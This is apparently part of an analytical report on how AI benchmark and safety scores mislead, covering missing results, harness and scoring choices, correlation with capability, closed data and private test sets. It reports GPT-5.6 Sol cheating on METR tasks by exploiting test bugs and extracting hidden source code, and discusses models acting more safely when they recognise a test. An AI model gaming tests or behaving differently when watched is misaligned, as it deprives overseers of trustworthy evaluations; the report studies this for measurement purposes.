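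The published average of 90 is 14 points too high, and the three published scores alone are not enough to correct it. A reader can still calculate that the average for all five models is between 54, if both missing scores were 0, and 94, if both were 100. An honest summary would give both the average of 90 for the three models with published scores and the range of 54 to 94 for all five.

Missing results can also reverse a trend. Suppose D improves from 60 to 70 the next year, its developer publishes the score, and the other scores stay the same. The published average falls from 90 to 85, although the true average has risen from 76 to 78. Comparing only A, B and C in both years would avoid the false decline, but it would also miss D's improvement.

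Leaderboard results are hard to compare over time when the set of models changes. Stanford HAI reports that the top models on one leaderboard for hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) had rates of 1.3% to 2.9% in one year's report and 1.8% to 5.4% in the next. It notes that the second range covers a different set of models, so the increase doesn't show that models became less truthful.

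Developers can also choose which benchmark results to publish. A company that runs ten safety tests and publishes the best three will look safer than one that publishes all ten, even if their models are equally safe. An independent leaderboard largely solves this problem because the developer doesn't choose the tests. Results missing from a leaderboard are also less likely to be the worst ones, since they may be missing only because nobody has tested the model yet.

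### Scoring rules and harnesses

Two capability tests from 2026 show how much a test's method can affect its results. Safety tests use the same components and could have the same problems.

The first is METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* points out that this length is the time a person would need, not how long the model runs.

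METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested on the same harness. It counts as cheating any attempt to exploit a bug in the test or use a method that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended on what METR did with these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
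|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | – |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, depending on how cheating is counted, even though both come from the same attempts by the same model. Counting cheating as failure can underestimate the model's ability, because it might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving out the attempts where the model cheated removed all the data for several of the long tasks, which is why the middle estimate is so uncertain, with an upper limit of more than five years of full-time work.

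The choice of rule for scoring cheating could also change a ranking. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had earlier reached at least 16 hours. Sol is behind it under the usual rule and far ahead if cheating counts as success. Applying the lenient rule only to Sol would be unfair. The order is uncertain even under the usual rule, because 16 hours is well within Sol's confidence interval. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, so a few results can change any estimate in this range. METR doesn't consider any of its three numbers for Sol robust.

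The second example comes from ARC Prize, a foundation that tests whether AI systems can work out the rules of unfamiliar games. It scores them on how efficiently they play compared with people. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave Astra two best scores on the same day, 62.7% on the Standard harness and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness lets a model keep only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed.

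| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the Standard harness, 54.9 points below Astra's best result there. At the three lowest levels of reasoning effort, changing the harness changed Astra's score by more than 54.9 points.

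Many news reports nevertheless compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that its own coverage did so without mentioning the two harnesses. The models differ by about 55 points on the Standard harness, and changing Astra's harness and reasoning effort accounts for the other 37 points of the 92-point gap. TNW's headline overstates the harness's role, because the model clearly mattered as well.

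OpenAI had already argued that the Standard harness underrated its models. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), it reported that Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the model kept its reasoning between moves and condensed old messages instead of losing them. OpenAI had an interest in finding a higher score. Its harness also measured the limit on Sol's memory in tokens (the pieces into which models split text) instead of characters, though OpenAI considers the two limits similar in practice. ARC Prize's results with Astra support OpenAI's main point that these settings matter a lot.

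The Standard harness is fairer for comparing developers because every model gets the same interface. The Provider Adapter harness is closer to how customers use the model, so it better reflects what the model can do in practice. In a test of dangerous capabilities, relying only on the lower score could understate what an attacker could do with the model. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now labels each result with its harness.

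### What to record with every score

A score is hard to interpret later without a record of how the tester produced it. The table shows what the record should contain, using the details that METR and ARC Prize published.

| Item | METR's 11.3 hours | ARC Prize's 62.7% |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and settings | GPT-5.6 Sol; METR had two versions and doesn't specify which one it used | GPT-6 Astra, max reasoning effort |
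| Date | Published 26 June 2026 | Published September 2026 |
| Benchmark version | Time Horizon 1.1 | ARC-AGI-3, Semi-Private set |
| Harness | ReAct | Standard |
| Judge and scoring rule | Cheating counts as failure | Efficiency compared with people |
| Number of runs | Not given | Not given |
| Who ran it | METR, with access from OpenAI | ARC Prize |

One of the two versions of Sol was "railfree", which presumably means it lacked some of the usual safeguards. Safety scores could differ greatly between two such versions, so a model's name alone isn't enough to identify what was tested.

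The number of runs matters because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. If a tester runs a benchmark five times and publishes only the best result, the score will tend to be too high. The record should therefore show the number of runs and whether the score is the average or the best.

It also helps to record a link to the original source, the date of copying and the reason for any missing score. An empty cell could mean that the developer did not publish a score, that the leaderboard has not tested the model or that the test does not apply. These details don't show whether a benchmark measures safety, which requires evidence from outside the benchmark.

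## Testing whether a safety score measures safety

If a safety score rises whenever models become more capable, the increase doesn't show that safety research has made progress. TruthfulQA, for example, has 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. A larger model has usually learned more facts and will answer more of these questions correctly, so scores could rise for years even if developers did no safety work.

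### Comparing safety scores with capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, devised a test for this problem. The title is their word for presenting improvements in capability as improvements in safety. The test has four steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense.
2. They rescaled the scores so that every benchmark had the same average and the same spread.
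3. They combined the scores using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum on which the models differ most. This sum is each model's capability score. It accounts for 70.8% of the variation in the chat models' results.
4. They adjusted each safety benchmark so that a higher score meant safer, then calculated its rank correlation with the capability score.

They also ran the test on 27 base models, which lack the extra training that turns a model into a chatbot, and got mostly similar results.

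The method assumes that one number can summarise capability. This still seems reasonable, since *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor accounts for 75% of the variation among 156 models on 10 benchmarks.

A rank correlation compares the order of the models on two measures. It is 1 if the orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Here is the calculation for five models:

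| Model | Capability rank | Safety rank | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 0 |

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n × (n² − 1))

With n = 5 models and a sum of 2, this is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9.

The correlation of 0.9 means that the safety benchmark ranks these models in almost the same order as capability does. It doesn't show why, and five models are too few to generalize much to others. Five of the 120 possible orders give a correlation of 0.9 or more, so a benchmark that ranked models at random would reach that level about 4% of the time. If model A had come last on safety and the others had kept their order, the correlation would have been −0.1.

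Ranks also don't reflect the size of the differences between scores. The correlation would be the same whether the safety scores ran from 50 to 90 or from 90.1 to 90.5, so Ren and colleagues also consider how steeply a safety score rises with capability.

### The results from 2024

The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other, so a safety benchmark with a similar correlation is hard to distinguish from another capability test. Ren and colleagues call anything below 0.40 low. These are some of their results for chat models:

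| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral judgements | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving replies that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −0.31 |
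| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinions | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. In machine ethics, scores on the test of moral knowledge rose with capability, while scores on the tests of behaviour fell. Ren and colleagues suggest distinguishing knowledge from behaviour in this way, but warn against relying on the distinction without measuring the correlations, because plausible arguments often failed to predict them.

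BBQ, the bias benchmark in HELM Safety, has two kinds of question. Some leave out the information needed to answer, so a model that names a person anyway may be relying on a stereotype. Scores on these questions had a correlation of −0.37 with capability. The others supply the answer in the text and mainly test reading, and scores on them had a correlation of 0.77 with capability. Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for reporting the reading questions as a measure of safety. If a table lists only "BBQ", readers can't tell which questions the score covers.

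The scoring rule can also bring capability into a safety measure. Calibration, for example, means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose model A is right 60% of the time and always says it is 60% sure, while model B is right 90% of the time and always says it is 100% sure. A is perfectly calibrated and B is overconfident. One common measure, the Brier score, adds the squared calibration error to a term that shrinks as accuracy rises above 50%:

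- A: 0² + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24
- B: 0.1² + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.10

A lower Brier score is better, and the score also rewards accuracy, so an overconfident model can score better than a well-calibrated one if it is accurate enough. Across the chat models tested, calibration measured by the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for calibration error alone.

### Newer models

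These correlations describe an earlier generation of models. All 26 had public weights, and the most capable were Mixtral 8x22B and Llama 3 70B. Studies from 2025 and 2026 use different benchmarks and simpler measures of capability, so they can't update the table, but they can show whether the general pattern has lasted.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. They measured capability with MMLU and GPQA, two tests of knowledge. They later added more models to two of the comparisons.

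| Safety test | First set of models | Larger set |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios | −0.44 (21 models) | −0.16 (40 models) |
| Resisting jailbreaks | +0.08 (21 models) | +0.34 (41 models) |

The jailbreak result differs from the negative correlations in 2024. More capable models may now resist jailbreaks better, perhaps because developers train their best models against them. But the attacks were different, and the change between Wang and colleagues' two sets could be due to chance.

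Other studies of behaviour also find that capability is a poor guide to safety. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests agents' tendency to take unsafe actions, reports a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and models' ratings on a popular leaderboard. In a biology test, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) finds that the most capable models often had lower safety scores.

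Comparisons within model families give similar results. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested older and newer models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios. The newer model behaved better in five families and worse in four. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a test about human rights, found that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability and 0.09 points lower on safety.

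Capability therefore explains much less of the results on these behaviour tests than on TruthfulQA or ETHICS. It can still affect scores, depending on the scoring rule. On R-Judge, which asks a model whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.71 between MMLU and accuracy averaged over safe and unsafe records. The correlation was 0.16 when they counted only how often models recognised safe records.

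### Objections to the test

Some safety properties may really improve with capability. A medical chatbot that makes fewer factual errors harms fewer patients, whether the improvement came from safety research or from a larger model. Ren and colleagues accept this, but argue that researchers should then work on problems that larger models won't solve. This advice is persuasive, but TruthfulQA scores can still help someone choose a chatbot, even though they can't measure the achievements of safety research.

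A correlation across models also doesn't show what caused a change. Companies with the most capable models may also spend the most on safety training, which would produce a high correlation even if capability did nothing for safety. After adjusting for capability, Wang and colleagues found that differences between developers accounted for about a third of the remaining variation in the blackmail and leak test and more than half in the jailbreak test.

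A better way to find the cause is to change one thing at a time. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) compares safe models with versions whose refusals have been removed, and separately compares models of different sizes. Scores for cooperating with human misuse changed a lot when refusals were removed but only a little with size. Scores for how realistic a scenario seemed changed with size but not when refusals were removed. Researchers can likewise evaluate a new safety technique by testing the same model before and after applying it. Ren and colleagues doubt that this practice would last once a benchmark became popular, because developers could raise their scores more easily by training a more capable model.

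Models from the same family are also not independent observations. Of the 26 chat models in the 2024 study, eight were versions of Qwen1.5 and five were versions of Llama, so two families made up half the sample. If one developer's training method happened to make its larger models more truthful, that single effect would be counted several times. The models ranged from 0.5 billion to 180 billion parameters, and a correlation across that range may be much weaker among the few leading models that a buyer would compare.

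Wang and colleagues' results show how unstable a correlation can be in a small sample. Across seven models, recognising safe records on R-Judge appeared to trade off against refusing or failing harmful tasks on another benchmark, AgentHarm, with a correlation of −0.64. Across 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. A quarter of random groups of seven from those 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Even in the larger sample, leaving out one developer's models gave correlations from −0.22 to +0.39, depending on the developer.

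Finally, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge, a benchmark whose scores don't correlate with capability may still measure nothing useful. Random scores wouldn't correlate with capability either. A low correlation can only rule out the possibility that the benchmark mostly measures capability.

R-Judge has a less obvious version of this fault. Its main measure is the F1 score for spotting unsafe records, which make up 52.7% of the dataset. A program that answers "unsafe" every time has a recall of 100% and a precision of 52.7%, which gives an F1 score of 0.69. Five of the 21 models tested scored lower than that, although all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent.

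Evidence for a safety score is stronger when it agrees with a different test of the same thing. After adjusting for capability, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and resistance to jailbreaks across 19 models. The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 0.17 to 0.97 when they varied which developers were included. Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so their agreement supports using AgentHarm to measure that compliance, but not safety in general.

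### Scores near the maximum

A benchmark stops being useful for comparing the best models when nearly all of them pass. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) calls a benchmark saturated if the top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score observed. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that Akhtar and colleagues found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks, which were not specifically safety benchmarks. Safety tests have the same problem. When Wang and colleagues tried a single well-known jailbreak, 11 of 22 models refused every request.

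Saturation can also hide a relationship between two tests, because models tied at a perfect score can't be ranked. With only that jailbreak, the correlation with AgentHarm was 0.50. Averaging over three jailbreaks left no model with a perfect score, and the correlation rose to 0.72.

When scores are near the maximum, failure rates are more useful to compare than pass rates. A model that improves from 98% to 99% safe replies has halved its unsafe replies, which could matter a great deal with millions of users. On a test with 400 prompts, however, that is a drop from eight failures to four, which could easily be chance. A tester would need about 2,300 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting such an improvement at the usual 5% significance level. Writing harder prompts is often easier, but the new scores can't be compared with earlier ones unless the tester also runs the new prompts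 on older models.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that can detect when it is being tested may behave more safely in tests than in ordinary use. Its score would then accurately measure its behaviour in tests but overstate its safety elsewhere. Adding more prompts wouldn't help, because the model could detect that those were tests too.

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, looked for signs of this in the pattern of a model's answers. They used many models' results to estimate each question's difficulty. A model that passes hard questions but fails easy ones has an unlikely pattern, even if its total score looks normal. Examiners use the same idea to detect when people cheat.

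The method was tested on models that had been told they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. Some were told to be cautious throughout the test, and others only for one type of harm or after a trigger phrase. The method caught at least 80% of the selective cases, at a threshold that also flagged 10% of ordinary models.

If only 5 out of 100 models behave selectively, the method would flag four of them, but also about ten of the other 95. A flag is therefore a reason to investigate a model but isn't enough to reject its score.

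Models that were cautious throughout the test are harder to detect, because their answers can form a normal pattern. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues detect them by comparing the new result with an earlier one, which fails if the model was equally cautious in the earlier test. The experiment used models that followed an instruction to behave differently, so its success rate may not apply to models that recognise a test on their own. Checking for such models requires comparing test results with behaviour in ordinary use, and developers hold most records of that behaviour.

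### Content that doesn't match the risk

Safety benchmarks often cover less than their names suggest. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 (81%) test only known risks with fixed triggers, such as a list of existing jailbreaks. Only two test for unforeseen behaviour. This gap is partly unavoidable, since nobody can write a question about a failure that nobody has imagined. But only 72 of the 210 benchmarks state which risks they leave out.

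Most safety benchmarks also weight all failures equally. Yu and colleagues found that 166 benchmarks (79%) rely mainly or entirely on pass rates, and only 36 distinguish levels of severity. Under a pass rate, insulting a user and explaining how to make a weapon could each lower a model's score by one point.

Yu and colleagues also propose multiplying a model's failure rate on each kind of request by how often people make that kind of request. If a model fails on 5% of requests in each of two categories, and one category makes up one in 1,000 of all requests and the other one in 100,000, then a million requests would produce about 50 unsafe replies in the first category and 0.5 in the second. This better estimates how often harm might occur, but it still needs a measure of severity, because a rare request could be far more dangerous than a common one.

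A model can also score well on a safety test because it is incompetent. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries to help a criminal and fails looks as safe as one that refuses. In Wang and colleagues' comparison of 18 models, the small Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm score, 0.89, and the second-lowest GPQA score. It also recognised only 4% of the safe records on R-Judge as safe. The AgentHarm score alone doesn't show how much of the model's apparent safety came from refusing, but reporting refusals and failed attempts separately would.

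### Composite safety indexes

Combining several tests can cover more risks, but a single number summarizes safety less well than it summarizes capability. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one factor explained only 47% of the variation among models on eight safety benchmarks, while three explained 77%. The three factors were strictness in refusing, truthfulness, and context-dependent harm.

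Models that scored higher on HarmBench also tended to score higher on a similar test of refusals (correlation 0.89). But they tended to score lower on a test of whether they answer harmless requests that look dangerous (correlation between −0.67 and −0.77). An average of tests like these can therefore stay the same while a model becomes much stricter.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies in six domains. Its experts decide for themselves how much each indicator matters. The institute averages the experts' grades within each domain, then averages the six domain grades.

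Each domain has the same weight, so an indicator tends to count for more in a domain with fewer indicators. If the experts weighted indicators equally within each domain, each of the four indicators in Existential Safety would count for 4.2% of the total, and each of the ten in Information Sharing for 1.7%. The four indicators based on model benchmarks would together make up just 7.4%. Whether a company answered the institute's own survey would count almost as much as its HELM Safety results. A high grade is therefore weak evidence that a particular model behaves safely.

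Changing the weights can change the ranking. Someone who cares most about present harm might give half the weight to the Current Harms domain and 10% to each of the other five. The new score is 0.6 times the published overall score plus 0.4 times the Current Harms score. The scorecard gives only letter grades for the domains, so each new score can only be calculated as a range.

| Company | Published overall score | Current Harms grade | Score with new weights |
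|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 1.32 | D− | 1.07–1.19 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | C− | 1.21–1.33 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | C− | 1.20–1.32 |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | 0.39–0.67 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | D− | 0.56–0.68 |

Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud overtake Meta, and DeepSeek may overtake xAI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind keep the top three places in the same order, so their lead doesn't depend on this choice.

A single expert's grade can also decide small gaps between companies. If four experts graded a domain and one of them raised Alibaba Cloud's grade from D to D+, a step of 0.3 points, the company's overall score would rise by about 0.013, which would probably put it ahead of Z.ai. The institute keeps individual grades confidential and not every expert graded every domain, so readers can't calculate how much the experts disagreed.

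For the 2026 edition, the institute added indicators for safety incidents and military use to Current Harms, and a new expert joined the panel. OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ to C in that edition, but unless the grade is recalculated with the old indicators and the same experts, it isn't clear how much of the fall reflects a change in the company's conduct.

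## Checking figures that rest on closed data

The grades that individual experts gave for the AI Safety Index are confidential, so readers cannot check the averages. Some much better-known figures have the same weakness. Stanford HAI's *Economy* (2026), the AI Index chapter on money and jobs, puts private investment in AI companies at $344.7 billion for 2025, but the deals behind that number are in a commercial database that only customers can search.

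There are three common reasons for keeping data closed, and what a reader can still check depends on the reason.

| Why the data are closed | Example | What outsiders can check | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vendor sells them | Quid's investment data | Definitions, published totals, the largest deals | The full list of companies and deals |
| A licence forbids republication | ETO's merged corpus | Labels on papers that are also in an open source | The licensed records and the merged result |
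| Secrecy protects a test | FrontierMath | Sample problems, who had access | Most questions and answers |

If the data is behind a paywall, a reader can ask whether a university library has a subscription. When a dataset is unpublished but was compiled from open sources, the reader can often rebuild much of it from those sources. Checking results on a secret test requires relying on somebody who has seen the questions.

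### How investment databases find deals

Private companies seldom have to announce how much money they raise, so vendors compile their databases from press releases, official filings, news reports, and information from companies and investors. Crunchbase relies heavily on submissions from investors and companies, which its staff and software check. PitchBook uses software to scan news and filings, and its researchers also contact companies directly. Both miss some unannounced deals and learn of others months late, so their totals for recent periods tend to rise as they add those deals.

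Crunchbase gives a company one or more industry labels. PitchBook gives it an industry code and may add "verticals", which are themes such as AI that cut across industries. Under either system, all the funding of a company labelled as AI usually counts as AI investment. If a hospital software company with a small AI team raises $100 million, the whole $100 million can count.

According to Stanford HAI's appendix, the AI Index's vendor, Quid, gets its investment data from S&P Global's financial database, Capital IQ, and fills the gaps with data from Crunchbase. Quid covers over 8 million companies and updates their details weekly.

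### What the AI Index asks Quid for

Quid searches companies' descriptions and websites for any of four terms: "artificial intelligence", "AI", "machine learning" or "deep learning". The appendix describes no manual step to remove companies that mention AI only in passing. Since 2023, companies looking for investors have had good reason to put "AI" on their websites, so some of the measured growth could come from companies that changed their description more than their business.

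The private investment figures include only companies that have raised more than $1.5 million in total over the whole period. A start-up that raises $1 million in 2024 and another $1 million in 2025 is too small for an edition that ends in 2024. It qualifies for the next edition, which should then count its 2024 deal as well.

The AI Index is inconsistent about the length of that period. The chapter counts funding since 2013, while the appendix gives the period as "the past 10 years" but dates it from January 2015 to December 2025, which is eleven years. The discrepancy hardly affects the 2025 total, but anyone rebuilding the first two years of the series would need to ask which start date is right.

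The type of deal matters much more. The AI Index's larger headline figure, $581.7 billion of "corporate investment" in 2025, adds mergers and acquisitions, minority stakes and public offerings to private investment. Mergers and acquisitions make up $214.4 billion (37%). In an acquisition, the buyer pays the previous owners, and the AI company may receive nothing. The private investment figure, $344.7 billion, is closer to the amount of new money that AI companies raised.

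Even that figure includes newly issued debt as well as shares, because Quid counts both as private placements. Our World in Data, which republishes Quid's figures, notes that they exclude companies' own research budgets, capital spending, public funding and companies listed on a stock exchange. Google's spending on research into its own models is therefore missing.

Some deals don't fit the definitions well. In July 2025, Google hired key staff from the coding start-up Windsurf and agreed to pay $2.4 billion in licence fees for some of its technology. Google got much of what an acquisition would have given it but bought no shares, so the deal probably falls outside all four types.

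### Different totals for the same year

Vendors' totals for 2024, as they stood in early 2025, differed by about half:

| Vendor | AI investment in 2024 | Growth from 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Quid | $150.8 billion | 45% |
| PitchBook | About $131 billion | 52% |
| Crunchbase | Just over $100 billion | Over 80% |

Quid's row comes from Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), and the PitchBook and Crunchbase rows come from figures those vendors gave the press. PitchBook and Crunchbase counted venture capital, which is a narrower category than the private investment Quid counted. Quid's search terms may also match more companies. Quid's $1.5 million minimum can't explain the gap, since it lowers Quid's total.

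The growth rates are harder to reconcile, because counting more kinds of deal than Crunchbase each year would raise Quid's total but not necessarily its growth rate. A claim that AI investment "nearly doubled" in 2024 fits Crunchbase's data and contradicts Quid's. Crunchbase is also a weak check on Quid because Quid uses some of Crunchbase's data, so PitchBook is a better one.

### No usable category for AI safety companies

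Quid divides private AI investment into 25 focus areas, from drones to legal technology, none of which is AI safety. The nearest is a combined area for AI infrastructure, models, research and governance, which received $143.2 billion in 2025. A company that audits AI systems might be counted there alongside companies that build data centres. It might also be in none of the areas, because the 25 amounts add up to $309.0 billion, which is $35.7 billion less than total private AI investment.

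The standard AI labels at PitchBook and Crunchbase are too broad to identify AI safety companies. A subscriber could search company descriptions for "AI safety", but would miss companies that use other words and include some that use the phrase only in their marketing.

Even with a better category, someone would have to decide whether to include Anthropic, which raised $13 billion in a single round in September 2025, about 23 times the roughly $566 million that philanthropists gave to AI safety that year. Counting it as a safety company would dwarf every other investment in the field, although much of its money pays for computing power and commercial products. Excluding it would leave out a company that publishes a lot of safety research. A short list of named companies and the amounts they announced would be more useful than any vendor's total.

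Lightcast, another of the AI Index's vendors, searches job advertisements for more than 300 AI skills, including "AI Safety" and "AI Alignment". The AI Index groups these two with ethical AI, AI literacy and data sovereignty, so the group's total can't be used to measure safety jobs. Separate counts for the two skills could help estimate how many safety staff companies want to hire, though not how many they already employ.

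### ETO's closed corpus and open labels

ETO describes only one of the five sources in its Merged Academic Corpus, The Lens, as commercial. This one source prevents ETO from publishing the corpus, because each article's record combines information from several sources.

Removing The Lens might not solve the problem, because data that are free to use aren't always free to republish. Wilinski had this problem with the merged database of 293 million papers. OpenAlex puts no restrictions on its data, but Semantic Scholar's terms limit use to non-commercial research, and a collection of patent citations has a similar condition. Wilinski left both out of the online copy and published scripts that download them to a user's computer and add them to the rest. Readers therefore get the complete method and most of the data, though running all of it requires about a terabyte of storage.

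ETO also lets outsiders check its work through its Emerging Technology Overlay for OpenAlex, a free set of tables with a row for every work in OpenAlex. Each row gives the work's OpenAlex identifier, the language of its title and abstract, and ETO's labels for eight subjects, including AI safety. Anyone can match the tables to OpenAlex, list the papers that ETO's classifier labels as safety research, and read them.

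A reader can therefore measure the classifier's precision on ordinary AI research, which ETO's documentation doesn't give. Judging a random sample of a few hundred flagged papers by hand would be enough.

Finding the papers that the classifier missed takes more care, because ETO runs its safety classifier only on works that another classifier has already labelled as AI. Works that the safety classifier rejects are marked "false" in the overlay, but works that the AI classifier rejected first have a blank safety label. A paper on regulating dangerous AI systems could easily be among the blanks, and a sample of works marked "false" would then miss it. Works without an English title or abstract are blank as well.

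ETO updates the overlay every month, so someone who keeps two releases can also find out why a count changed by comparing the labels on works that appear in both. If those labels are the same but the number of safety papers from 2020 has risen, the extra papers came from new records, not from a change in the classifier.

A count from the overlay won't match the Almanac exactly. OpenAlex may list a preprint and its journal version separately where ETO has merged them, and the count leaves out papers found only in ETO's other sources. The overlay also has no affiliations, so a count by country has to use those in OpenAlex. A small mismatch therefore wouldn't show that ETO had made a mistake.

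### Private test sets

One reason to keep a benchmark secret is that models learn from public text. Suppose a model can solve 40% of a 300-question test without having seen the answers, but its training data included the answers to 30 of the questions. It will get those 30 right and 40% of the other 270, for a score of 46%. The six extra points come from memory, and nobody could tell that from the score alone. Secrecy also helps with some safety tests, since publishing questions about making weapons could itself be dangerous.

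When a benchmark's questions are private, outsiders can't check them for errors and have to trust whoever controls access. FrontierMath has both problems. Epoch AI introduced this set of several hundred difficult mathematics problems in November 2024 and kept nearly all of them private. The following month, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, far more than any earlier model. Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark only after that announcement.

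OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote them hadn't known about OpenAI's role. Epoch said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the arrangement earlier, but admitted it should have pushed harder to be open with contributors. It also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems.

There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke that agreement. But a private test prevents developers from training on the answers only if they don't have them, and for OpenAI's models, FrontierMath relied on OpenAI's promise not to train on them. The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. That doesn't show cheating, because OpenAI's higher announced score came from a different version of the model with more computing power.

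A better check is to hold back some problems from the developer. A model trained on the other problems should score lower on the held-back ones. The check is weak if the held-back set is small. For example, if the developer has seen 250 problems but not another 50, and the model scores around 40%, a gap of up to about 15 percentage points between the two sets could be due to chance.

In June 2026, Epoch published a corrected version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Not every error changes an answer, so this doesn't mean that 42% of earlier results were wrong. But if the answer key is wrong for 10 out of 100 problems, a perfect model scores 90, while a model that can solve half of the problems scores about 45. The better model loses twice as many points, so the two look more alike than they are. Scores from before and after the correction shouldn't go in the same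 chart.

Publishing a few problems could have revealed the errors much sooner. If 42% of the problems have errors, a random sample of ten has a 99.6% chance of including at least one faulty problem, though someone would still need the skill to spot the error. The sample has to be random because developers probably choose to publish the examples they have checked most carefully. A benchmark's owner could also let a few independent experts review the private questions, publish a record of who has had access, and release old questions once new ones replace them.

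### The case for closed data

Vendors can fairly say that open sources don't offer the same coverage. Lightcast collects advertisements from more than 51,000 job sites, removes duplicates, and extracts the employer, industry and skills from each one. It also compares its data with the US government's public survey of job openings and claims to capture over 99% of demand.

This kind of cleaning costs money. OpenAlex is free, but many of its records lack an author's institution, and Papers with Code is no longer active. A vendor whose customers complain about errors has a reason to fix them and the income to do it.

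Users of closed data also value a series whose past figures don't change every year. Quid's totals for corporate investment from 2013 to 2023 are identical, to the nearest $10 million, in the 2025 and 2026 editions of the AI Index. OpenAlex, by contrast, added 190 million works in a single rewrite.

Unchanged totals can hide a problem, though. In the 2025 edition, Stanford HAI warned that Quid constantly adds companies to its database, which sometimes raises the reported investment for specific years. If the AI Index doesn't recalculate earlier years, its recent totals include companies that the old ones would have missed, and growth would look faster than it was. The identical totals suggest that the earlier years may not have been recalculated, because a growing database should have changed at least some of them slightly.

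Closed data can still come with a method that others can repeat. For its chapter on science, Stanford HAI counted AI papers in the Web of Science, which is also a commercial product. The appendix gives the search terms, subject categories, document type and date of the search, 20 March 2026. Any subscriber can run the same search and compare the result. Quid's part of the appendix is less complete. It describes a combination of keyword searches, Quid's own language model and "other smart search features", but not how the model and these features affected the AI Index's results.

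### Checking one figure

A reader without a subscription can still test a figure like the $344.7 billion in six steps:

1. Find the original source.
2. Get the query and the definitions.
3. Compare the figure with other editions.
4. Rebuild a part of it from open data.
5. Compare it with an independent source.
6. Write down what remains unchecked.

News reports often credit the $344.7 billion figure to Stanford, but the chart's listed source is Quid, which took the deals from Capital IQ and Crunchbase. Our World in Data's version isn't an independent source, and its numbers differ because it converts them to 2021 dollars. American prices rose by about 19% from 2021 to 2025, so $344.7 billion becomes roughly $290 billion.

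The appendix gives the query's four search terms, the $1.5 million minimum and the definition of a private placement. It doesn't specify whether Quid records the amount investors announce or the amount they have paid so far. The difference could change the 2025 total considerably, because OpenAI's $40 billion round alone equals 12% of it.

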